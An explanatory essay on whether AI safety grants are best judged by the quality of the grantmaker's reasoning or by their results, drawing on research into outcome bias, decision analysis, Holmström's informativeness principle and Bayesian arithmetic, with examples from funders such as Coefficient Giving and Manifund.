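# Judging grant decisions by the quality of their reasoning rather than their outcomes

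## What it means to judge a grant by its reasoning

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its funders make many grants whose results nobody can foresee, such as grants for a new way to inspect what goes on inside a language model or for a training programme that does not exist yet. Anyone who later wants to know whether a funder chose well can look at how the work turned out. They can instead judge the grant by its reasoning, which means asking whether the reasons the funder had when making the decision were good and whether they held up.

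### What a grantmaker knows at the time

A grantmaker, the person who investigates an application and recommends or refuses the money, usually starts with little information. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in 2026, requires applicants to answer only four questions: what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and the logistics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* quotes the platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, who points out that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively and that outsiders often cannot tell how much more money an organisation could use. The grantmaker fills the gaps by reading earlier work, calling referees and talking to people in the field.

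The grantmaker forms a view of the applicant, the plan, and what would happen to the work without the grant. *Hits-Based Giving*, by the large American funder Coefficient Giving, lists what its staff weigh: the importance of the problem, whether other funders neglect it, whether there is a workable way to make progress, the applicant's track record, and the best and worst plausible cases. If the staff are not sure what success would look like, they do not fund the project. A grant also has to clear a "bar", the minimum expected return that justifies spending the money on it. So the grantmaker has to compare this gamble with the others the same money could fund, without knowing which would succeed.

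### Five terms

A *grant rationale* is a funder's reasons for a grant, written down when the decision is made. Suppose a funder gives a researcher $150,000 to test whether her method for reading the internal workings of a small model also works on a large one. The funder might write that she has already made the method work on two small models, that she has access to enough computing power, and that no other funder is considering her. The funder might also estimate the chance of success at 15% and explain that this is enough because success would let developers check models that they cannot check now.

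A *process audit* is a later review that grades the decision by this recorded reasoning and by whether the stated reasons turned out to be true. The reviewer asks whether 15% was a sensible figure and whether the grantmaker had looked at other uses of the money. The reviewer also checks whether the researcher had the computing power and whether another funder was about to pay. These claims can all be true even if the method fails.

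The remaining terms name ways in which knowing the result distorts the judgement of a decision, and writers often confuse them. *Outcome bias* means rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, an effect that psychologists have measured in experiments. Suppose two reviewers read the rationale above, and one is told that the method worked while the other is told that it failed. The second gives the same file a lower mark. *Hindsight bias* means believing, once the result is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. After hearing that the method failed, a reviewer with hindsight bias comes to think that it had a 1% chance all along, which would make the grant worth a fifteenth of what the grantmaker supposed.

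*Resulting* is a poker term for judging a decision by its result. In the Nautilus interview *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), Annie Duke, a professional poker player who trained as a psychologist, described it as linking the quality of an outcome too tightly to the quality of the decision behind it. A poker player may lose a hand after playing it perfectly, whereas a chess player who loses can be fairly sure of having made a bad move. Duke's best-known example is from American football. In the last half-minute of the 2015 Super Bowl, the Seattle coach, Pete Carroll, called for a pass one yard from the goal line. The other side intercepted it, and the newspapers called it the worst play in Super Bowl history. Duke thinks the call was very good, and that the headlines would have been quite different if the pass had been caught.

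Resulting is the habit of inferring a decision's quality from its outcome, and outcome bias is the distortion this produces in the grades. Hindsight bias can contribute to both, but a reviewer who remembers the odds perfectly can still show outcome bias. A dated rationale that states a probability gives some protection against hindsight bias, since the reviewer can look the number up. It gives much less protection against outcome bias, because a reviewer who knows that the project failed may read "15%" and still mark the grantmaker down.

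Duke accepts that results carry some information, but she objects to treating them as a perfect signal, especially in a small sample. Fifteen car accidents in a year are evidence about a driver, she remarks, but one accident is only weak evidence.

### Good and bad decisions, good and bad results

If a good decision can have a bad result and vice versa, there are four combinations, which the table illustrates with invented grants. "Good decision" here means good given what the grantmaker knew or could have found out with reasonable effort.

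| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | $200,000 goes to two researchers to build a test for deception in language models. The grantmaker has read their earlier work, talked to two sceptics, and put the chance that a developer adopts the test at 30%. Two developers adopt it. | $150,000 goes to the researcher with the method for reading small models. The grantmaker puts success at 15%, explains why that is enough, and checks her access to computing power. The method breaks down on large models. |
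| Bad decision | $300,000 goes to a friend's summer fellowship. The grantmaker has not read the plan or asked who will teach. One fellow, working on an idea she brought with her, finds a serious flaw in a common safety technique. | $400,000 goes to a new policy institute because its founder says that a ministry has promised to work with him. Nobody rings the ministry. It has made no such promise, and the institute closes within a year. |

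Results alone show which column a grant belongs in, but a funder deciding whom to trust with next year's budget wants to know the row, which shows whether the grantmaker decided well. Grading by reasoning and grading by results give different verdicts when a good decision turns out badly or a bad one turns out well. The second case, the fellowship, is more dangerous. A failed project at least prompts questions, while the friend's fellowship will probably get a larger grant next summer. Wharton's *How to Learn from Wins and Losses and Other Lessons from Poker* reports Duke's remark at a sports business conference that people mostly use a good outcome to justify a bad decision.

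### Hits-based giving

In AI safety, many grants fall in the right-hand column by design. *Hits-based giving* means funding many grants that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to make up for them. Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he and Cari Tuna approved grants. He wrote that the organisation was open to work that is more than 90% likely to fail, if the expected value is high enough.

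Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with a $1 million grant that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000 for the second), so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. Karnofsky then argued that the risky kind will often be better. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, to Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill, and to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the return. He conceded in a footnote that famous successes may make this kind of giving look better than it is, since the failures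 around them are harder to count. Later the same year, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to have it carried out.

When most grants are expected to fail, a single failure is very weak evidence about the grantmaker's skill. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled grantmaker's grants succeed 10% of the time and a careless one's succeed 5% of the time, and that a funder thinks it is equally likely to have hired either. After one failed grant, the probability that it hired the skilled one falls from 50% to 48.6% (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95)). A success would be more informative, raising the probability to 67%, but successes are rare. Even the skilled grantmaker has a 12% chance of making twenty grants without a success (0.9 to the twentieth power).

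You can sometimes learn more about a grantmaker's reasoning from how a project failed than from the fact that it failed. If the project's method broke down on large models, that was a known risk. But if the project relied on a promise that a ministry never made, the grantmaker should have phoned the ministry to check.

Karnofsky also expected good hits-based grants to look bad from outside. The best ideas would often lack strong evidence and expert support, so the funder would seem overconfident and badly informed, and he admitted there was some real risk of this being true. He distinguished a hits-based funder from an arrogant one by its conduct, namely whether it communicates its doubts, has worked to understand the case against its own idea, and deals honestly with people. A reviewer could look for at least the first two in a grant's file, though Karnofsky warned in the same essay against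 expecting to justify every grant fully in writing.

Coefficient Giving now takes a somewhat more moderate view. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates tend to be too optimistic, and sees that as a practical reason to sometimes favor safer options. Its investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts. The argument that failure is uninformative therefore applies fully only to the speculative part of its portfolio, which in the early years of AI safety was most of what there was to fund.

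### Who funds AI safety, and the money of 2026

Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to Forbes India. It reports more than 6,000 grants and $8 billion in giving since 2014 across all its causes. Its funding for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

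The other funders in the field work differently. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a small group of fund managers decides on the grants. Manifund gives individuals called regrantors a budget to hand out on their own judgement, and it also runs *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which several evaluators advise wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and in an earlier round donors could choose how much to defer to each one. Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator four times, reports that evaluators in the 2026 round received over 200 applications and were nominally committed to 30 hours of work. This allowed about nine minutes per application, although he spent well over 30 hours.

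Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company and its employees have committed further shares. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledges are not binding, that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the total value of the commitments depends on the share price. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the established funders are also heavily exposed to AI companies, in which case a crash would reduce both existing and new funding. Nobody knows what share of the new money will go to AI safety. Still, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects historically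 large increases in AI safety funding, according to a public discussion recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*

Most of the new donors have other jobs and will rely on someone else's judgement. On Lightcone Commons they can choose whose evaluations to follow, and the evaluators earn 2% of the money that passes through them. In the announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's team describes its evaluators as people "with strong track records". It is not obvious what counts as a track record in a field where most grants fail and the rest take years to show results. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its cohorts have grown from five fellows to around 100, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Coefficient Giving presents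 this as an early bet that succeeded, and it may well have been a good decision. But the story was picked from thousands of grants and told seven years later, so it fits the top left cell of the table as well as the bottom left. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early AI bets "have aged really well and look quite prescient". He is also judging decisions by their results, though he has a decade of results rather than one.

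A donor who can sell shares in spring 2027 has to pick evaluators long before the results of last year's 200 grants are in. Process audits, which grade the reasoning behind a grant, might help if they are faster and fairer than waiting for results. A reviewer can read a rationale the day after the decision, but some of the stated reasons may take nearly as long to check as the result itself. A fair audit would give equal grades to grantmakers who reasoned equally well, regardless of their luck, how well they write memos, or who reviews them.

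## The case for grading the decision and ignoring the result

The surest way to keep luck out of a decision's grade is to ignore the result. People who take this view care about results as much as anyone, since results are why funders make grants. But they think a reviewer who already has the grantmaker's information and reasoning learns nothing more about the quality of the decision from how the project turned out.

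### How decision analysts define a good decision

The view comes from decision analysis, a method for choosing under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, helped to pioneer the field and named it in 1964, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering 'decision analysis'*. He thought any decision should rest on a three-legged stool. *The Clarity Test*, from Strategic Decisions Group (SDG), a consulting firm Howard co-founded, describes the legs as what we want, what we can do, and what we know. With all three, someone can calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest. The calculation uses the probabilities and values the decision maker had good reason to hold at the time, so the later result cannot change the answer.

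According to GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making*, which uses the example of a winning lottery ticket, a decision should be judged by the decision maker's alternatives, information, values and logic at the time, not by its outcome. The psychologist Ward Edwards, quoted in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), called every real decision a bet, whose quality must depend "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". He thought this a very familiar and elementary point. Some writers on management even call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality", a phrase that appears in the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on American transport officials' experience.

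Howard's firm expanded the stool into a framework called *decision quality*, which has six elements: the frame, the values and trade-offs, the commitment to action, alternatives, information and logic. Coffman, who evaluates foundations' programmes, discusses the first three in an article she co-wrote for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The table applies all six to the invented $150,000 grant to the researcher who wants to try her method for reading small models on a large one.

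| Element | What a reviewer asks | A good answer for the $150,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Did the grantmaker pose the right question? | The question was whether to pay for one test on one large model, and not whether this kind of research deserves support in general. |
| Alternatives | What else could the money have done? | The grantmaker considered a $40,000 pilot on a medium-sized model and the two next-best applicants. |
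| Information | Did the grantmaker know enough? | The grantmaker read the results from the two small models, confirmed the access to computing power, and rang the other likely funders. |
| Values and trade-offs | What did the funder want, and what would it give up? | The funder accepted an 85% chance of failure because success would let developers check models that they cannot check now. |
| Logic | Does the conclusion follow? | At a 15% chance of success, the full test has a higher expected value than the pilot or the other applicants. |
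| Commitment to action | Did anything happen? | The funder paid in time for the researcher to start, and named someone to follow up. |

A reviewer could check every answer in the right-hand column on the day of the payment. The elements also depend on one another, so a grantmaker who never thought of the $40,000 pilot may have made a poor decision even if their arithmetic about the full test was correct.

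"Information" is the hardest element to grade, because a grantmaker could always have found out more. Decision analysts measure this with the *expected value of information*, the most a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Suppose that a $150,000 grant has a 15% chance of success, that success would be worth $2 million to the funder, and that the grantmaker is 80% sure nobody else would pay for the project. If somebody else would have paid, the grant adds nothing. Making the grant without checking has an expected net value of $90,000 (0.8 × 0.15 × $2 million, minus $150,000). Calling the other funders first raises this to $120,000, because the grantmaker keeps the $150,000 in the 20% of cases where one of them would have paid. The calls are therefore worth up to $30,000, and skipping them is a mistake even if it turns out that no other funder was interested.

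Another referee might be worth nothing. If the referee could only move the estimate from 15% to 12% or 18%, the grant would go ahead either way, since it breaks even at about 9%. Coffman and her co-author cite Douglas Hubbard, a specialist in measurement, who finds that many of the variables in a typical decision model have an information value of exactly zero. This standard therefore requires grantmakers to look for facts that might change the decision, but does not penalise them for ignoring the rest.

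### Baron and Hershey's experiments

Decision analysts find it obvious that the quality of a decision is separate from its outcome. Baron and Hershey, of the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether other people separate the two. It is often reasonable to give lower marks to decisions that end badly, because a bad outcome may be a sign that the decision maker overlooked something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey gave their subjects everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, and then told them the outcome. Under those conditions, the outcome should not affect the grade.

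In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The design probably understates the effect, since each student rated both versions of a case and many remembered and repeated their first answer.

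A second experiment, with 41 students, tested one explanation for the bias. A patient's death during surgery may draw attention to the risk and make the argument against operating look stronger. The students' ratings of the arguments fitted this explanation when a physician chose surgery but not when the patient did, so it explains the bias only in part.

Subjects may have doubted that the medical cases gave them the full story, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected their ratings when he took the $200 instead. They rated that choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. The effect of these missed outcomes was about half as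 large as that of real ones. Funders face the same situation when they reject a project that then succeeds with another funder's money.

Most of the students agreed that they shouldn't judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects of the first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven showed a clear bias. Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher. In the fourth experiment, with 29 students, the researchers left out the ratings of anyone who thought that the outcome should count. The remaining students still gave slightly higher ratings after a success, by 2.9 points on a 60-point scale for the decision and 3.4 points on a 100-point scale for the physician's competence. Some of those who defended counting the outcome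 thought that good luck was a lasting trait of certain doctors.

These findings may apply less well to grants because the probabilities are less certain. The 8% in the surgery case came from many past operations, while the 15% in a grant file is one person's estimate. When a project with an estimated 15% chance fails, the failure is slight evidence that the estimate was too high, so it may be reasonable for a reviewer to lower the grade a little. Baron and Hershey also tested a case with less certain probabilities, in which one study put the risk of death at 12% and another at 4%, and the bias was about the same size. But grantmakers usually have much less evidence than two studies that roughly agree, and an experiment with 29 subjects could have missed a difference. The experiments still suggest why a written rationale is useful. If the grantmaker records the evidence behind the 15%, the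 reviewer is closer to the position of the students, who knew everything the physician knew and had no good reason to consider the outcome.

The fifth experiment is closest to a donor's choice. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a course on decision making to imagine a classmate who picks one of two decks of cards for both of them. A red card wins each of them $20. One deck is half red, and nobody knows the mixture in the other, the "mystery deck". After two draws, the students said whether they would let the classmate go on choosing. In one version, the classmate draws from the mystery deck, wins, and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is a small error, because the red card suggests that the mystery deck has more red cards than black. In another version, the classmate draws from the mystery deck, loses, and switches, which is correct. After the wins, 13 students became more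 willing to let the classmate decide and 1 became less willing, while after the losses 3 became more willing and 12 less. Over 40% of the students in these two versions did not change their minds, but those who did mostly moved towards the worse decision maker. Donors choosing whose grant recommendations to follow could easily do the same, and they have much less information about the odds than the students had.

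### A replication, and evidence from outside the laboratory

The 1988 study tested the heart-surgery case on only twenty students. Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong repeated it with 692 people recruited online, after registering their predictions in advance. Each person saw only one ending, as a reviewer normally would. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations, against 0.53 in the original, though the change of design makes the two figures hard to compare. When the patient made the choice, the gap was 0.77. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 1988 study.

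The replication is stronger evidence that the bias exists than that people violate their own standards. Nearly all of Baron and Hershey's students said that outcomes should not count. In the online sample, most participants thought that someone judging a decision should take its outcome into account, and only 44 said that it should not count. Those 44 still rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded (1.71 against 0.96). Participants answered the question about outcomes after grading the decision, so some may have been defending the grade they had just given. Even so, a funder cannot assume that its donors or reviewers already accept the decision analysts' principle and only need help applying it.

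Aiyer and colleagues mention two other limits. Before grading, participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded, which may have made the outcome more prominent in their minds. The study also had no group that graded the decision without learning the outcome, so it is impossible to tell whether success raised the marks or failure lowered them. A funder would want to know whether it is giving its successes too much credit or judging its failures too harshly.

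Participants in a survey experiment lose nothing by being wrong. Professional sport has better-paid judges, and its close games help isolate luck, because a team that wins by one point has usually played about as well as a team that loses by one. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied basketball coaches in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*. According to Aiyer and colleagues' summary, coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. The coaches were also reviewing their own decisions, which Baron and Hershey had not tested. But a coach might change the team to satisfy the owner or the fans without believing that the old plan was wrong. Coaches also know how close the game was, whereas a grantmaker whose project has failed does not know whether it nearly worked.

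Aiyer and colleagues describe two other experiments that are closer to grantmaking. König-Kersting and others found that the outcomes of risky investments affected how much people trusted a financial agent, even though chance alone determined those outcomes. Emerson and others sent peer reviewers fabricated manuscripts that were identical except for their findings, and the reviewers were more willing to recommend the version with positive results. These reviewers resemble the people who would audit AI safety grants, since they were judging research and were used to assessing methods. However, they were deciding what a journal should publish, and a reviewer may think a positive finding is more useful to readers without thinking the study was better designed.

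None of these researchers studied a funder reviewing its own grants. The effect may also be smaller among professionals, as Aiyer and colleagues cite work suggesting that outcome bias in medicine weakens with seniority. *How Shortcuts Cut Us Short* (Beer and Coffman, 2014) lists five mental traps common among foundations, and outcome bias is not one of them. Escalation of commitment is, meaning the habit of continuing to fund something because one has already spent so much on it. Beer and Coffman observed that foundations rarely abandon a bet or admit that it failed. Unlike the people in the experiments, a funder like that gives too little attention to bad results.

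### Duke on what judging by results does to decisions

Annie Duke's defence of Pete Carroll's pass in the 2015 Super Bowl shows how to grade a decision without its result. She puts the chance of an interception at 1% to 2%. That alone does not prove the call right, since even a rare disaster can be a reason to choose something else. She also argues that Seattle had 26 seconds and one time-out, and that a dropped pass would have stopped the clock and left time for another play.

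Suppose, for illustration, that any play from the one-yard line scores half the time and that Seattle has time for two runs. Running twice would then score 75% of the time. A team that passes first can still run twice if the pass falls to the ground. If the pass scores 50% of the time, falls to the ground 48% of the time and is intercepted 2% of the time, the chance of scoring is 50% plus 48% × 75%, or 86%. On those numbers the pass is clearly the better call, even if it is intercepted. Carroll agreed only that it had the worst result of any call ever.

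An analyst can look up how often teams complete such passes, but nobody can look up how often a method that works on two small language models also works on a large one. Duke describes a version of this difficulty in Nautilus, saying that in most real decisions we have not examined the coin and do not know whether it is fair. A grant reviewer can reason the way Duke does but usually has to argue about the numbers.

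Annie Duke's more important point for funders is that judging decisions by their results pushes people towards conventional choices in future. The expected play was to hand the ball to Marshawn Lynch, an excellent short-distance runner. When Duke asks people to imagine that Lynch had run and failed, they predict headlines saying that the New England defence was too good. The conventional choice draws less blame when it fails, so a coach whose job depends on a few results has a reason to call the run even if the pass is better. Duke calls this a "defensive crouch" and thinks it explains why professional coaches were so slow to adopt unconventional plays that the statistics favoured.

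The same incentive would affect a grantmaker choosing between a well-known university laboratory and a student's side project. People will attribute the laboratory's failure to the difficulty of research, but if the student fails, they will ask who approved the grant. A funder that judges its staff by results may therefore lose the unusual grants on which hits-based giving depends. Duke argues from thought experiments and her experience with audiences and clients, so the size of this effect is uncertain. It should be weaker in foundations where nobody follows up on failures.

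In related experiments, Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They had predicted the opposite until a pilot study proved them wrong, and they suggest that people judge their own choices in advance by the outcome they expect. For a funder, raising a project's chance of success from 5% to 10% is worth as much as raising it from 85% to 90%, if success has the same value in both cases. A grantmaker with this tendency would put too little work into long shots. For example, they might not help a speculative project find a second engineer because it will probably fail anyway.

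Duke proposes hiding the result: someone who wants advice on a decision should describe the situation only up to the moment of choice. She learned this from other professional players. In Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), the statistician Mark Otto recounts that one of them, Erik Seidel, cut her off the first time she began a story about losing to bad luck, because there was nothing in it to learn from. When everyone already knows the result, Duke suggests asking the group why the decision might have turned out the other way. A grant reviewer can read the rationale and grade the decision before opening the final report. Research by Sezer and others, cited by Aiyer and colleagues, found that outcome bias shrank when people considered the decision maker's intentions before judging. Hiding the result will not work for a famous success like MATS, and AI safety is a small enough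 field that reviewers hear most of the news. A funder that reviews its grants within a few weeks of making them avoids the problem, since there is no result yet.

### Fairness as freedom from luck

The complaint that people are judged by their luck is much older than decision analysis. Baron and Hershey open their paper with a passage from Antoine Arnauld, who wrote in 1662 that when someone acts as wisely as the foreseeable circumstances permit and still meets misfortune, people censure him and then find a defect in his character to explain it. The fairness argument turns this complaint into the principle that people should answer only for what they knew or could have found out.

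When successes are rare, equally skilled grantmakers often get different results. If two of them each make ten grants with a 10% chance of success apiece, there is about a 69% chance that they will finish with different numbers of successes. A funder that gave next year's budget to the one with more successes would usually be rewarding luck rather than skill.

The principle also denies credit to a grantmaker who funded a friend's fellowship and got lucky. This is easy to neglect in practice. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A funder that audits only its failures will never discover which of its successes were due to luck. It will also treat its staff unfairly, since only the unlucky will have to defend their reasoning.

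Grading is fair in this sense only if the reviewer can see what the grantmaker saw. Much of what decides a grant, such as the impression an applicant made on the phone, may never reach the file, and a grantmaker who expects an audit has a motive to describe that impression favourably. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes become useful to a judge when the decision maker has a lot of private information, especially if they also have a reason to mislead. The case for ignoring results is therefore strongest when the file is complete and honestly written, and it weakens as the reviewer has to guess more of what the grantmaker knew.

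## The case for letting results count

A reviewer never has all the information the grantmaker had. The file may record that an applicant seemed capable but not how she reacted when the grantmaker pressed her on the weakest part of her plan. An experienced grantmaker may also have good instincts that nobody could write down. If this missing information affects which projects succeed, the results contain evidence about the grantmaker's judgement that the file lacks. People who want results to count can agree with the decision analysts that good decisions sometimes end badly. They add that a reviewer has to infer the quality of a decision from incomplete evidence, including its result.

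### What the file leaves out

Suppose two grantmakers write equally persuasive rationales, and both usually put a project's chance of success at 15%. One notices things in conversation that separate strong applicants from merely plausible ones, and 20% of her projects succeed. The other misses these things, and 10% of his succeed. A reviewer who read only the files would keep giving them the same grade, even though the first grantmaker's projects succeed twice as often.

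Baron and Hershey accept this argument. They think a judge may reasonably use the outcome to infer what only the decision maker knew, which they call *actor information*. For example, someone who knows only that a space-shuttle accident happened can reasonably start by guessing that somebody decided badly. Baron and Hershey deliberately designed their experiments so that the decision maker knew nothing the judge didn't. The results therefore don't show that a grant reviewer, who usually lacks some of the decision maker's information, should ignore outcomes.

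Baron and Hershey mention another legitimate use of outcomes. Someone who keeps drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition gradually learns what is in it. Similarly, if a funder gives thirty projects a 15% chance of success each and all thirty fail, its estimates were probably too high, since this would happen less than 1% of the time if they were right. This kind of learning needs a series of similar decisions, and one failure adds very little.

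Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when it is justified to judge decisions by their outcomes. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, they objected that research on this habit had failed to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz answered that their objection relies on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". A grant reviewer could easily commit this fallacy. Careless decisions usually lead to failed projects, but so do careful decisions about speculative work, so a failed project need not have come from a careless decision. If careless decisions fail more often than careful ones, though, a failure is some evidence of carelessness. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they fail.

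### The informativeness principle

Economists came to a similar conclusion by studying how to pay people whose work an employer cannot observe. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considered an "agent", who decides how hard to work, and a "principal", such as an employer, who sees only the payoff, which depends partly on luck. He showed that an additional signal allows a better contract if and only if it reveals something about what the agent did that the principal could not already infer. Under this result, now known as the *informativeness principle*, even an extremely noisy signal can still have some value.

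The simplest version of the mathematics comes from his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). If the principal already has a signal x, a further signal y is worthless when

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

Here e is the agent's effort, and f is the probability (or probability density, for continuous quantities) of seeing x and y together, given that effort. The right-hand side splits f into the probability of x given the effort and the probability of y given x. Since effort appears only in the first part, anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y.

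For a grant, let e stand for the quality of the grantmaker's judgement, x for the file and y for the project's result. The decision analysts in effect claim that the equation holds, because once the reviewer has read the file, the result depends only on luck. Baron and Hershey made it hold by telling their students everything the physician knew. It does not hold for the two grantmakers above, whose files look the same but whose projects succeed at different rates. Both sides can therefore accept the formula and still disagree about how complete grant files are.

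The principle also helps a reviewer decide which features of a result matter. Holmström gives the example of a householder whose precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take. The best insurance policy charges the householder a fixed sum for any burglary and covers the rest, since the size of the loss is not evidence of the precautions taken. In another of his examples, a repairman should earn more if a machine broke down because of a part outside his control. A grant reviewer who reasoned like this would want to know why a project failed, and would ignore the size of a success unless the grantmaker's skill affected it. Comparisons with other people's results under the same conditions also help, because they show how much of a result was due to the conditions.

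*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as the result that economists believe to be the most robust in this literature. But as Holmström points out, the theorem doesn't show how valuable a signal is, which matters when the signal costs money to collect. The theorem is also about motivating people. In the model, the employer can work out in advance how hard the agent will work under a given contract, so she has nothing left to discover, even though the best contract looks as if she were drawing inferences from the results. A donor choosing between grantmakers of unknown skill does have to draw inferences. Holmström also came to think that strong financial incentives inside firms are often harmful. His work therefore supports looking at results much more than it supports tying a grantmaker's salary to them.

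### How much one result reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a result should change a donor's mind. In the earlier example, a good grantmaker's grants succeed 10% of the time and a mediocre one's 5%. The donor starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that her grantmaker is good rather than mediocre. After each result, she multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result from a good grantmaker divided by its probability from a mediocre one.

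For a hit, the ratio is 10% ÷ 5%, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 1. For a failure, it is 90% ÷ 95%, or about 0.95, which changes the odds so little that it takes thirteen failures to cancel out one hit.

| Record | Probability that the grantmaker is good |
|---|---|
| One hit | 67% |
| One failure | 49% |
| Twenty failures | 25% |
| One hit and nineteen failures | 42% |
| Two hits and eighteen failures | 60% |

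A single failure is much weaker evidence about a grantmaker than a single hit, but failures add up. One hit in twenty grants is mild evidence against the grantmaker, since a good one would average two. A donor who heard about the hit but not the nineteen failures would put the chance that the grantmaker is good at 67% instead of 42%.

Even the hit should change the donor's expectations only modestly. Before seeing any results, she should give the grantmaker's next project a 7.5% chance of success, halfway between 5% and 10%. After one hit, she should raise that to 8.3%. She would need a much longer record to tell two funders apart with any confidence.

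Failures are uninformative here only because nearly all of these grants fail, whoever makes them. If the grants were safe ones that succeeded 90% of the time for a good grantmaker and 80% for a mediocre one, a failure would lower the probability that the grantmaker is good from 50% to 33%, while a success would raise it only to 53%. A funder that makes both kinds of grant would therefore be right to worry about a failed conference but not about a failed attempt to invent a new research method.

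By this arithmetic, a failed speculative project would lower a careful donor's confidence in the grantmaker by about one percentage point. That is no reason to choose conventional options instead, as Annie Duke worries people do when they are judged by their results. Most donors don't do this calculation, though, and Baron and Hershey warn that even when the judge's lack of full context makes outcomes relevant, people may give them too much weight.

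Donors can also use the rationales and the result together. If reading the rationales had already made a donor 80% confident that the grantmaker was good, a hit would raise that confidence to 89% and a failure would lower it to 79%.

### Manifund's argument from one grant

The boldest recent argument from results in AI safety is *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). It claims that a single project, backed with $143,000 in 2023, justified Manifund's entire regranting programme, which had cost $5.2 million.

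The project began as a six-month study of developmental interpretability, an approach to understanding neural networks by watching how their internal structure forms during training. It became Timaeus, a research organisation. Four regrantors gave it its first funding in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave it $455,000 later that year. Coefficient Giving followed with grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

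Manifund calculates what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. The comparison comes from *impact markets*, in which the backers of a nonprofit project would hold something like shares in the good it does and could sell them to later funders. Manifund was set up to create such markets, as its *What happened to impact markets* explains. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a return of 53 times. At that rate, the $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, which is more than the programme's entire budget.

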